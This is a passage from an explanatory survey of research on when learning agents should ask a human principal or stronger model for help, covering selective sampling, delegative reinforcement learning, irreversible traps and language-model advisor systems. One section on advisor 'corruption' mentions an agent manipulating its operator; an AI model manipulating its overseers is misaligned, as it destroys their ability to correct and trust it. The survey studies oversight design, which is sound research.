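Low confidence can have two causes, though. The robot may have few answers about a junction, in which case asking will help. Or the owner may hardly care which road it takes there, and name the fast road 52% of the time. A well-calibrated robot's confidence would then settle at 52% however often it asked, so if it had to reach 80% before it stopped asking, it would ask forever.

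Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, avoid this by comparing the prediction with the agent's remaining uncertainty about it. The agent has a class of models, each of which predicts how likely the principal is to name each action in each state. It fits one of them to the answers so far. The *margin* in a state is the fitted model's probability for the likeliest action minus its probability for the second likeliest. The agent then finds Δ(s), the furthest that any other model could be from the fitted one in state s while still agreeing closely enough with it in the states the agent has already asked about. In the simplest version, the agent asks if

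margin(s) ≤ 2Δ(s)

An error of Δ could lower the leading action's probability by at most Δ and raise its rival's by at most Δ. If the margin between them is larger than 2Δ, every remaining model picks the same action, and the agent doesn't need to ask. Suppose the robot predicts that the owner would say "fast" 80% of the time, a margin of 0.6. It asks when Δ is 0.4, but not once Δ has fallen to 0.1. At the junction where the owner is nearly indifferent, the margin is only 0.04, so the robot keeps asking until Δ falls below 0.02, which it eventually does.

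Over T decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues proved that with high probability

regret ≤ εT_ε + L/ε

number of questions ≤ T_ε + L·E/ε²

Regret here is the number of extra times the agent's action differs from the principal's answer, compared with always taking the principal's most likely action. T_ε is the number of decisions where the principal's own margin is at most ε, and each bound holds for whichever ε makes it smallest. L measures how hard the models are to fit. For a finite class, it is about the logarithm of the number of models.

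E is the *eluder dimension* of the class, roughly the length of the longest series of states where, at each new state, some model in the class is clearly wrong despite nearly matching the truth on the earlier states. For models that are weighted sums of d features, E is about d.

If the principal's margin is always above some ε, T_ε is zero and neither bound grows in proportion to the number of decisions. An owner with β = 0.5 who prefers one road by 4 has a margin of 0.76. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.20 and the bound on the number of questions is about 15 times higher.

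Some classes of models require many questions under any method. Sekhari and colleagues constructed a class of √T models for which any agent that asks fewer than √T questions has a regret of at least √T on some problem. This happens when each model has its own exceptional state, because the agent can identify that state only by asking in it.

The method doesn't weigh the benefit of an answer against the burden of asking. A Boltzmann-rational owner has a small margin exactly where the two roads are nearly equal in value, so the method may use its T_ε questions at junctions where a mistake would do the owner very little harm. A robot that made this comparison would take either road there without asking.

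### Principals who slip during long tasks

For tasks with many steps, Sekhari and colleagues apply the same test at every step. Applying DAgger's theory directly would require the principal to have a clear preference in every state the agent might reach. That is a strong requirement, since a driver may be sure what to do on ordinary roads but not in an emergency they have never met. The new bounds count a low margin only in states the principal would visit if they never made a mistake. When the margins in those states are clear, the bounds on regret and questions grow with the square of the number of steps in a run, but hardly at all with the number of runs.

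Recordings can be a poor substitute for questions when the principal makes mistakes. An owner who chooses the right road 88% of the time completes only 8% of 20-junction rounds without a mistake, and about three in a million 100-junction rounds. A robot that only watches may never see most of the ideal route, while one that asks can drive along it and get advice at each junction.

Sekhari and colleagues constructed tasks of H steps on which any method that learns only from demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them to perform nearly as well as a principal who never slips. Foster and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about inconsistent principals because they required the agent only to match the principal, slips included.

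In a test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent that chose when to ask performed as well as methods that did not choose when to ask, and it asked far fewer questions.

### Letting the principal decide when to help

The principal can also decide when the agent needs help. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person and an agent face a long series of tasks. The agent knows the part of the reward specific to each task, such as a reward for parking a car, but not the part the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a policy for each task. The person is "surprised" and demonstrates the best policy only if the proposed one falls short of it by more than ε.

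The agent only needs to know which reward weights are still possible, not how probable they are. It encloses them in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension for each unknown weight, and plans as if the weights at the centre were the true ones. A surprise shows that the demonstrated policy is better than the proposed one, so the true weights must lie on one side of a cut through the centre. The agent then encloses that half in the smallest possible ellipsoid.

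With d weights, each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a factor of exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts never remove a small region around the true weights, so the process has to end. The number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

For three weights and ε = 0.1, this is about 100, no matter how many tasks follow or who chooses them. If an adversary picks the tasks, the best number any method can guarantee is at least proportional to d·log(1/ε).

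An agent that can choose the tasks learns much faster. Suppose the robot could set a toll on the fast road at every junction and watch what a perfectly consistent owner did. Each demonstration would show whether the owner thought the fast road was worth the toll at each junction, which would halve the range of possible preferences there. Eight demonstrations would narrow a range of 16 to about 0.06. Amin and colleagues proved that this kind of search needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

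These results assume perfect demonstrations. A single mistaken demonstration may cause the agent to discard the true weights permanently. The bound also covers only the number of demonstrations, not the work of judging every policy the agent proposes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake. This is harder to accept when the owner cares about noise but sees only when the parcel arrived.

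Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, reduce what the teacher has to check to a single number. Their agent can see the rewards it earns but doesn't fully know how the world works. Before each attempt, it reports the total reward it expects, U. The teacher knows the value of their own policy, V, and gives a demonstration if

U < V − ((k − 1)/k)·ε

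Here ε is the shortfall the teacher will accept, and k, which is at least 2, sets how accurately the agent must learn to estimate values. If ε = 1 and k = 2, a teacher who can earn 10 intervenes when the agent expects to earn less than 9.5.

If the agent expects too little, it probably doesn't know about a good plan, or wrongly believes the plan would fail. It will never try the plan, so it can't discover the mistake on its own. If it expects too much, it will try its plan, get less than it expected and learn from the result. The teacher therefore helps a pessimistic agent and leaves an overconfident one to experiment, which would be a bad policy where mistakes can't be undone.

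Walsh and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations depends on how many pessimistic mistakes the agent can make, not on everything it has to learn. A demonstration is especially valuable for something like a lock with n switches, where the agent might need 2ⁿ attempts to find the combination but the teacher can show it once. In a simulated block-stacking task, the agent needed demonstrations only to learn when each action was possible, and it learned how often the actions failed on its own.

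### Language models that consult a stronger model

The cost of an answer is easy to measure in money when a language-model agent consults a larger model. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller, ARIA, to decide when a cheap model should consult an expensive one. Both models were versions of Google's Gemini. ARIA can request advice before the next instruction, when progress stalls, or just before the agent delivers its work. The cheap model still carries out the task, and ARIA allows at most four consultations per attempt.

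ARIA doesn't use the cheap model's stated confidence, because language models are often poor judges of their own errors. It sorts each moment into one of 24 situations according to the stage of the work, whether an error has appeared, and whether the agent has already had advice. From training runs, it learns whether consulting or staying silent in each situation leads to a higher average score:

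score = success − λ · (c/D) · N

Success is 1 or 0, N is the number of consultations, c is the average cost of a consultation, and D is the average cost of consulting at every opportunity. With λ = 0.10, consulting at every opportunity costs about a tenth as much as a solved task is worth.

Sowietzki and colleagues compared ARIA with ten other arrangements on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), varied computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and simulated customer service (τ²-bench). The table shows the share of tasks solved and the total test cost for the most informative comparisons.

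| Arrangement | Software repairs | Computer tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Cheap system decides when to ask | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Advice at every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
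| Advice at fixed points and when stuck | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Expensive model alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

On the software repairs, ARIA consulted 2.78 times per task and the random arrangement 2.53 times, so most of ARIA's 20-point lead over the random arrangement must come from better timing. Its lead over advice at fixed points (2.75 consultations) is less certain, because each figure averages three runs over only 40 or 50 tasks. On the varied computer tasks, where the same situations recur less often, learning when to ask cost less than the fixed rule but did not achieve a higher success rate.

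The best timing also depended on the work. In software repair, 54% of ARIA's consultations came just before delivery, while in customer service 82% came in the middle of the task. When Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated the software-repair policy with λ = 0.50, it consulted 1.55 times per task and solved only 29.3% of tasks.

The agent also has to act on the advice it receives. In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on software repairs, the main problem was that the cheap model had ignored its advisor.

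When left to decide for itself, the cheap system asked only about 0.4 to 0.6 times per task, usually late. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) suggests that language models may judge this badly partly because they lack explicit probabilities. It studied agents that could give up some reward to run a test or look something up before committing to an answer. In a puzzle about finding a prize in one of three boxes, a small model followed the policy the paper treats as optimal in 23% of cases. When the prompt stated the probability that each box held the prize, this rose to 94%, and the average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625.

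Factual questions didn't come with such probabilities, so Ding and colleagues estimated the model's chance of answering correctly without looking anything up. This raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. The model could apparently make the comparison when someone supplied the numbers, but real tasks seldom come with reliable ones. These experiments also didn't test asking a principal, who might be harder to predict than a box or a search engine.

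### Turning advice into a reusable rule

An answer is worth more if the agent can use it again. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) has an agent attempt each training task eight times and looks for states where the agent took different actions across attempts. It scores each such state by the mutual information between the action and the attempt's outcome. A choice that always leads to the same outcome scores zero, however unpredictable it is.

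The highest-scoring decisions go to an expert in a single call. The expert writes a short rule and describes the mistake it prevents. The agent first attempts each new task without the rule. If it fails and a check finds that mistake, it tries again with the rule. Liu and colleagues can repeat the process with fresh attempts, using one expert call per round.

The expert was Claude Opus, a language model standing in for a human specialist. Liu and colleagues tested four smaller models on database queries, crafting items in a game, command-line scripts and customer service. After one expert call, accuracy was on average 8.3 percentage points higher than the unaided agent's. Choosing the best of up to ten rounds for each combination of model and task raised this to 11.7 points, but that figure overstates the gain because the choice used the test results. Four other ways of turning experience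 into written advice, with the same expert available, each gained no more than 1 point on average.

Some of SynAct's gain may come from the second attempt, which requires some way of telling the agent that it has failed. The method of picking decisions mattered less than expected. In an early comparison, picking them by mutual information gained 12.5 points and picking them at random gained 8.2, but the difference after one round disappeared under the final test procedure. A random sample may be nearly as useful because the expert sees many decisions at once and looks for recurring mistakes.

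Choosing carefully mattered more when the expert could help during individual test tasks. Three attempts plus advice on selected tasks beat ten unaided attempts in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, by 11.6 points on average. Liu and colleagues say they have not tested whether a human expert would write the same rules, or how much it would cost to have one write them.

### Consulting people

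In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) did use human advisors. Ten people with experience of the game *Minecraft* each helped an agent through 15 tasks. The system, AHCE, uses a simple rule to decide when to ask. The agent tries to correct itself and requests help once it has failed more than three times in a row. Through training, the system learned how to question the person and turn their replies into a plan. The training used general question-answering problems, with nothing about *Minecraft*.

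The agent alone completed 64% of medium tasks and 10% of hard ones. In a simpler arrangement, the person read a log of the agent's actions and gave advice directly. This raised success on hard tasks to 68% and took an average of 310 seconds of the person's time per task. The trained questioner raised success on hard tasks to 82% and took 79 seconds of the person's time. On medium tasks, success with the questioner reached 96% with 33 seconds of help.

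Wang and colleagues measured how much time the person's help took but did not report the number of consultations, so their results can't be compared directly with ARIA's. They also varied how many times the agent had to fail before asking. On one hard task, making a stone pickaxe, raising this threshold from one to three cut the person's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, success fell sharply because the agent was often stuck beyond recovery by the time it asked.

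### What a price per answer leaves out

Wang and colleagues measured the time from when the person began reading the agent's question to when they submitted their advice. This leaves out any wait before the person starts reading and the time someone with other work would need to get back to it. The reported averages also can't show whether people became slower or less accurate over their 15 tasks.

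A delay is bad for the task as well as the person. If the robot stops at the junction to ask its owner a question while the owner is in a meeting, the parcel will be late, which matters most to an owner who values speed. The robot can avoid the delay by asking before it sets off, but it then has to predict which junctions it will reach.

Each interruption has a cost, however many questions the robot asks. Suppose an interruption costs the owner 0.2 and each answer a further 0.02. After the first "fast", asking for up to two more answers one at a time costs 0.27 on average, while asking for both in one interruption costs 0.24. But the value of 0.32 depends on the two answers being independent, and an owner who hears the same question twice in a row will probably just repeat the answer. The robot would do better to group questions about different junctions that bear on the same preference.

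Fatigue can reduce the value of the answers themselves. Suppose the owner gives the first answer with β = 0.5, then gets tired of questions and gives the next two with β = 0.25. Two "slow" answers would now only bring the odds back to even, so the two extra questions are worth nothing, compared with 0.32 if the owner were attentive. If β drops to 0.1, the robot should still be 77% sure that the owner values speed after hearing "slow" twice. But a robot that assumes β is still 0.5 would switch to the slow road, so asking the two extra questions would lower the expected value of the trip by 0.40, even if the answers were free.

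## Asking when a mistake cannot be undone

Until now, when the robot took the wrong road, the owner lost part of the value of one trip. Suppose a flood has weakened the bridge on one of the two roads. If the robot drives onto that bridge, it falls into the canal and never delivers anything again. The robot has 1,000 trips ahead of it. It can't detect the damage, and it assigns each bridge a probability of 1/2 of being the weak one. Assume a trip over the sound bridge is worth 6, whichever road it is on.

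If the robot picks a road to see what happens, it has an even chance of losing all 6,000, so its expected regret is 3,000. If it refuses to leave until it is certain, it earns nothing, and its expected regret is 6,000. Both figures double if there are twice as many trips.

### Why ordinary guarantees fail

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning are for *sublinear* regret, which means total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step falls towards zero. The canal is a *trap*, which Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as a state that rules out such a guarantee, because once the agent is in it, regret grows at least in proportion to the length of the task.

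Kosoy's example uses two environments. In one, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't have low regret in both.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide the task into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one. Still others measure regret from the agent's current state, so a robot in the canal is compared only with the best it could do from there. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed to give guarantees of these kinds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If the delivery robot chose a road at random on 1% of its trips and took the sound bridge on the rest, it would have a 99.3% chance of ending up in the canal within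 1,000 trips.

A recommendation can teach the robot which action is safe before it makes a mistake. If the owner knows about the flood and says "slow", the robot learns that the slow road is safe without anyone driving onto the weak bridge.

How much the robot can rely on one answer depends on whether the owner makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 0.5, a difference of 6,000 in Q-value makes the chance of naming the weak bridge about e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so one answer is enough. But if the owner mixes up the names of the roads 12% of the time, whatever the stakes, one answer leaves a 12% chance of ending up in the canal. The robot would need seven independent answers that agree to bring this chance below one in a million.

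The robot can at least ask again before acting on a recommendation, but under *delegation* the owner chooses and carries out the next action, so any mistake the owner makes takes effect immediately.

### Delegating a step

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that knows neither the reward nor the environment. At each step, the agent can act for itself or delegate to an advisor who knows both. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and what happens next. This is a special case of the cooperative game between a human and a robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. Because the agent never sees a reward, it has to use the advisor's choices to learn both what the advisor wants and which mistakes cannot be undone.

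The agent starts with a list of candidate *universes*, each consisting of an environment and a reward function, together with a model of how the advisor would behave there. In the version that Kosoy uses for the proof, the agent decides when to delegate as follows:

1. After each observation, it revises the probability of every universe and discards any whose probability has fallen below a small threshold.
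2. For each action, it works out the expected loss, which is how much value the action would give up compared with the best action, averaged over the remaining universes.
3. If the smallest expected loss is below a set limit, it takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

The theorem concerns agents with a long planning horizon t, roughly the number of future steps that still matter after discounting. The agent has a list of possible universes, which may be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered. If the true universe is on the list and the advisor is rational enough in every universe on it, some policy brings the agent's value as close as desired to the best possible value as t grows, whichever universe is true. An agent that plans optimally by Bayes' rule also achieves this if its prior gives every universe on the list a nonzero probability.

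The result doesn't require a Markov decision process, so what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far. Kosoy adds that the theorem extends to cases with a penalty for each delegation, which would represent the advisor's time.

### How rational the advisor must be

The advisor may make mistakes, but they must be more likely to choose the best action than any other. Errors that lose more value must be less likely, with β setting how quickly the probability falls, much as in the Boltzmann-rational model. Kosoy scales value so that the whole future is worth between 0 and 1, and on that scale β must grow faster than t^(2/3).

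A reader's comment below Kosoy's post explains the exponent. The agent loses value in two ways, by choosing badly itself and by delegating to an imperfect advisor. Suppose it acts alone whenever its expected loss is below t^(−1/x)/β, for some number x. It acts alone on nearly all of about t steps, so these losses add up to at most about

t × t^(−1/x)/β = t^(1 − 1/x)/β

An advisor of this kind loses roughly 1/β per choice, so each delegation adds about that much loss. The agent delegates at most about t^(2/x) times, because each delegation provides information roughly in proportion to t^(−2/x) and the agent has only a limited amount of uncertainty to remove. The total loss from delegating is therefore at most about t^(2/x)/β.

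A higher limit means fewer delegations but more mistakes by the agent. The two losses balance when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, so x = 3 and each loss is about t^(2/3)/β. The total loss shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the agent delegates about 100 times (ignoring constants) and loses about 200/β in total. With a horizon of a million steps, it delegates about 10,000 times, or on 1% of steps.

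The condition seems to require the advisor to become more careful as the horizon grows partly because of Kosoy's scale, on which one trip is only about 1/t of the whole future. An owner with a fixed β of 0.5 per unit of reward therefore has a β proportional to t on that scale, and this grows faster than t^(2/3). Kosoy makes a similar observation about an advisor who chooses by the next reward alone, in an environment where nothing else matters.

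Another reader asked how such an advisor could keep the agent safe when it has some probability of taking any action, including a fatal one. Kosoy agreed that the advisor might fall into a trap. But if a trap destroys half of all future value, the chance of choosing it is at most about e^(−β/2) per delegation. With β above t^(2/3), this chance shrinks so quickly that the total risk across all delegations also goes to zero.

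This exponential fall is the hardest part of the condition to believe of a human advisor. An advisor who meets it may be careless about small things but almost never about large ones. An owner who mixes up the names of the roads 12% of the time doesn't meet it, even if they know exactly which bridge is weak.

### When the advisor stops being reliable

An advisor's answers can also stop reflecting what the advisor wants. Kosoy calls this *corruption* and gives three examples: someone sabotages the channel between the operator and the agent, the agent manipulates the operator, or someone else takes the operator's place. In the delivery robot's case, a neighbour might answer the owner's phone.

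The theorem still holds if the agent can avoid corruption for a long time while keeping most of the available value, and if the advisor is extremely averse to corruption. Until corruption happens, the advisor must act as if the agent would pursue the worst possible outcome from then on. Such an advisor avoids anything that leads to corruption, and the agent learns to do the same without needing a separate way to detect that its advisor has been replaced.

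Kosoy considers this aversion much too strong in general. By the time corruption occurred, the agent might have learned enough to recognise it and carry on alone. The condition also requires the advisor to foresee corruption, which is difficult if the agent is manipulating them.

A reader also found a gap in the definition of "avoidable", which protects only against events that do lasting damage. Under this definition, an agent can count being hit in the face with a brick on round 2 as avoidable even if it is hit every time, as long as the injury causes no lasting loss.

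### When the agent can see the reward

If the agent can see its rewards, it needs much less from the advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced this version, and the 2019 paper developed it. An advisor is *ε-sane* if they never take an action that destroys long-term value and always have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. With ε = 0.01, the advisor might take a best action only about once in a hundred times. The agent learns from the advisor which actions are safe, then uses its own rewards to work out which of them is best.

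Each of the agent's hypotheses now consists of an environment and a policy for the advisor. The 2019 algorithm works in blocks of steps:

1. At the start of a block, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
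3. After each step, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. If it kept them, it could go on delegating to the advisor because of a far-fetched hypothesis under which the advisor would never take some ordinary action.

The delivery robot begins with two hypotheses about which road has the weak bridge, and a sane owner would never drive onto that bridge. Neither road passes the check, so the robot delegates to the owner. The owner takes the slow road, which rules out the hypothesis that its bridge is weak. From then on, the robot can take the slow road by itself.

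Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon in steps. Kosoy proved that total regret grows in proportion to h^(3/4) and the number of delegations in proportion to h^(1/4). Leaving out constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations, and a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 1 million and 100 delegations, so average regret per step falls from 10% to 1%.

The agent rarely delegates because it does so only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, and each delegation is informative. Delegating at every step would not keep regret low, because a sane advisor may choose almost at random when no action is dangerous.

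The constants in the regret bound are large, however, and include a factor of N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε = 0.1, and both the bound's unspecified constant and the paper's measure of how bad a recoverable mistake can be equal 1. Guaranteeing a regret below a tenth of the maximum then requires a horizon of about 550 billion steps. The analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

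### Chances of survival that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of hypotheses about the world. They call the principal a mentor. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs.

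Suppose the delivery robot is 99.9% safe on each trip. Its average shortfall is only 0.001, but its chance of surviving 1,000 trips is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not average regret, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. They define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's.

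The agent never sees a payoff, since in reality one learns only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it knows comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some basis for applying an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: an action that the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

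|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The constant L limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable with distance.

Even with this assumption, an agent can't in general be safe while asking few questions. In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the proof divides this range into many equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent can't use an answer about one section to infer which action is safe in another.

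Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues proved that as the number of steps T grows, the worst-case regret of any agent that asks on a share of steps falling to zero approaches 1, the highest possible value.

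### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The proof works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough to learn in ordinary problems, where no mistake is catastrophic.

Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this condition. One requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best possible learner by choosing the situations. The other requires a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations in which the policies in the class can produce every combination of answers. More policy classes have a finite VC dimension. For example, the class of rules "take the slow road if traffic is above some level" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because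 an opponent can keep choosing traffic levels close to the cut-off. But the VC version also requires situations to come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and normally picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
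2. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have answered differently.
3. At every step, it checks what the chosen policy would do. If the mentor has already recommended that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. If not, it asks.

The learning method limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the test limits how much harm each departure can do. Suppose situations differ in one feature and T is a million. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent asks whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away. It departs from the mentor's choice about 100 times, and each departure adds about 0.0001 to the risk, so its total regret is about 0.01.

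This becomes much harder with more features, because most situations are then far from any earlier one. With n features, the regret bound falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives these two factors, again without constants or logarithms.

| Features | Regret, a million steps | Steps with a question | Regret, a billion steps | Steps with a question |
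|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.05 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.37 | 61% |

With ten features, the guarantee is of little use even after a billion steps. A driver or a surgeon attends to far more than ten features, although a good description of the situation might reduce the number that matter.

### From survival to reward

A mentor's guidance should also help the agent do its job. Plaut and colleagues had left open whether an agent that asks few questions could earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when some actions are irreversible and it gets no second attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it could in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, under similar assumptions about local generalisation and the mentor's policy class.

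The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees its payoffs. The agent behaves the same whatever they are, so the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation at once. The payoffs can represent survival, but they can also describe how likely an action is to lead to particular states. The guarantee about catastrophe then becomes a guarantee about where the agent ends up compared with the mentor. The proof combines this with a limit on how much reward the agent loses through its own choices.

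The 2025 paper allows infinitely many states, which matters because a real robot never meets exactly the same situation twice. Kosoy's 2019 analysis assumes a finite number of states, and its agent has to calculate a posterior over a finite list of hypotheses. However, the 2025 paper guarantees only that the agent approaches the mentor's performance, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance even with a poor advisor, as long as the advisor is sane. The 2025 guarantee also weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features and a million steps, the leading factor in both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is still 53%.

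Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a deliberately pessimistic agent. It plans for the worst of the world models it still considers plausible, and it can defer to a mentor instead of exploring for itself. According to Plaut and colleagues, most earlier work with mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's, concentrates on safety. Any reward guarantees in that work compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so they don't account for losses caused by past mistakes.

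### When nobody is available to ask

A mentor may be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can always decline to act, for a reward of exactly 0. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Acting earns a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount.

Caution is provably necessary. If the agent always acts on the first step, however strange the situation, its expected regret can be infinite when extreme situations are common enough. But if all situations are very far from familiar ones, a single experiment could lose as much as the whole task could gain, and no agent, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret.

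Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and never acts outside it. Inside the boundary, it divides situations into small groups and acts in each group until evidence shows that acting there does harm. The boundary's distance from the most familiar situation grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, T, and is about 14 units for a million steps. Average regret falls towards zero for any fixed distribution of situations, though slowly if there are many features or extreme situations are frequent.

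The agent does make mistakes inside the boundary, and the method relies on those mistakes being limited. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any single loss. But a robot that ends up in the canal can't make up for that loss, however long the owner waits.

### How much the principal has to understand

The main objection to relying on an advisor is that the advisor would have to understand much of what the agent was doing to recognise every trap. Whether a step is catastrophic may depend on facts that only the agent knows and on what it plans to do next. If an AI system is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who is perfectly sane in everyday life but doesn't know how reactors work may still approve a fatal step.

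Kosoy accepts part of this. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls its own requirement unrealistic for humans. It also calls the theory unsuitable for modelling the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, because the theory assumes an advisor who can already avoid all of them. Kosoy later extended the approach to advisors with a small chance of losing long-term value.

A corollary in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the more general reply. Suppose the advisor has uncertain beliefs about the environment and acts nearly rationally on them. Suppose also that the agent's prior treats those beliefs as *calibrated*, so that things the advisor considers 90% likely are true 90% of the time. Then, as the horizon grows, the agent's expected value, according to the advisor's beliefs, approaches that of the best possible plan. Kosoy argues that this is the most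 anyone can expect. If an action is fatal in one possible world and essential in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, no method can guarantee a good result in both.

This is a good answer to the demand for a guarantee in every possible world, but it is less reassuring about the reactor, because the agent inherits the advisor's mistakes. If the delivery owner hasn't heard about the flood and confidently recommends the road with the weak bridge, the robot can fall into the canal even though it did as well as the owner's beliefs allowed.

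The result is better if the owner knows that there has been a flood but not which bridge it damaged. They would keep the robot at home until somebody had inspected the bridges, and the robot could learn to wait too. So the advisor has to recognise when they don't know enough, but doesn't have to recognise every trap. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes the related point that Kosoy's example scheme still needs people to behave well in some ways, such as by giving well-calibrated probabilities of success.

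Kosoy has also suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. An agent that learned from such an advisor would write down its plans too. Because the advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it worked, the agent would not do so either. A critic replied that this amounts to requiring the agent's reasoning to be transparent. Kosoy answered that transparency would at least arise from the learning process, without a separate technique. The idea has not been formally analyzed, and it works only if the written explanation is true and the advisor can understand it.

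The corollary also assumes the 2017 set-up, with its demanding condition on rationality. The 2019 theorem still requires the advisor to avoid traps in the actual environment, whatever they believe about it.

Plaut and colleagues avoid part of the objection by measuring the agent against its mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. But when the mentor is unsafe, low regret is weak evidence that the agent is safe. A mentor who is 99.99% safe at each step has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 100,000 steps, and an agent with the same chance of survival has no regret. Plaut and colleagues recommend that high-stakes applications have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

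The objection therefore matters least for tasks that people already do safely, such as driving or routine surgery, where the principal can recognise most of the dangers, and most for plans that only the agent understands. For those plans, the theorems still leave the advisor with a choice between refusing every step they can't follow, which keeps the agent safe but gives up whatever the plans could have achieved, and approving such steps at the risk of a mistake that can't be undone.

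### From proofs to working systems

These results are almost entirely mathematical. Kosoy's 2017 posts and 2019 paper consist of definitions, theorems and proofs, and the main results of both papers on asking a mentor for help are theorems too. Liaw and Plaut include some numerical simulations, but their agent has no mentor. No one appears to have published a test of any of these algorithms with a human principal, or on anything larger than a small problem. Other researchers have run experiments on safe exploration, including some with people who block dangerous actions, but those experiments don't test these guarantees.

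Computing time is one obstacle, because the 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in its approximation of the class. With 1,000 steps and a Littlestone dimension of 5, the paper's formula gives up to about 47 trillion policies. Kosoy's agent needs a complete model of the environment and the advisor for each hypothesis, and one of these models has to be right.

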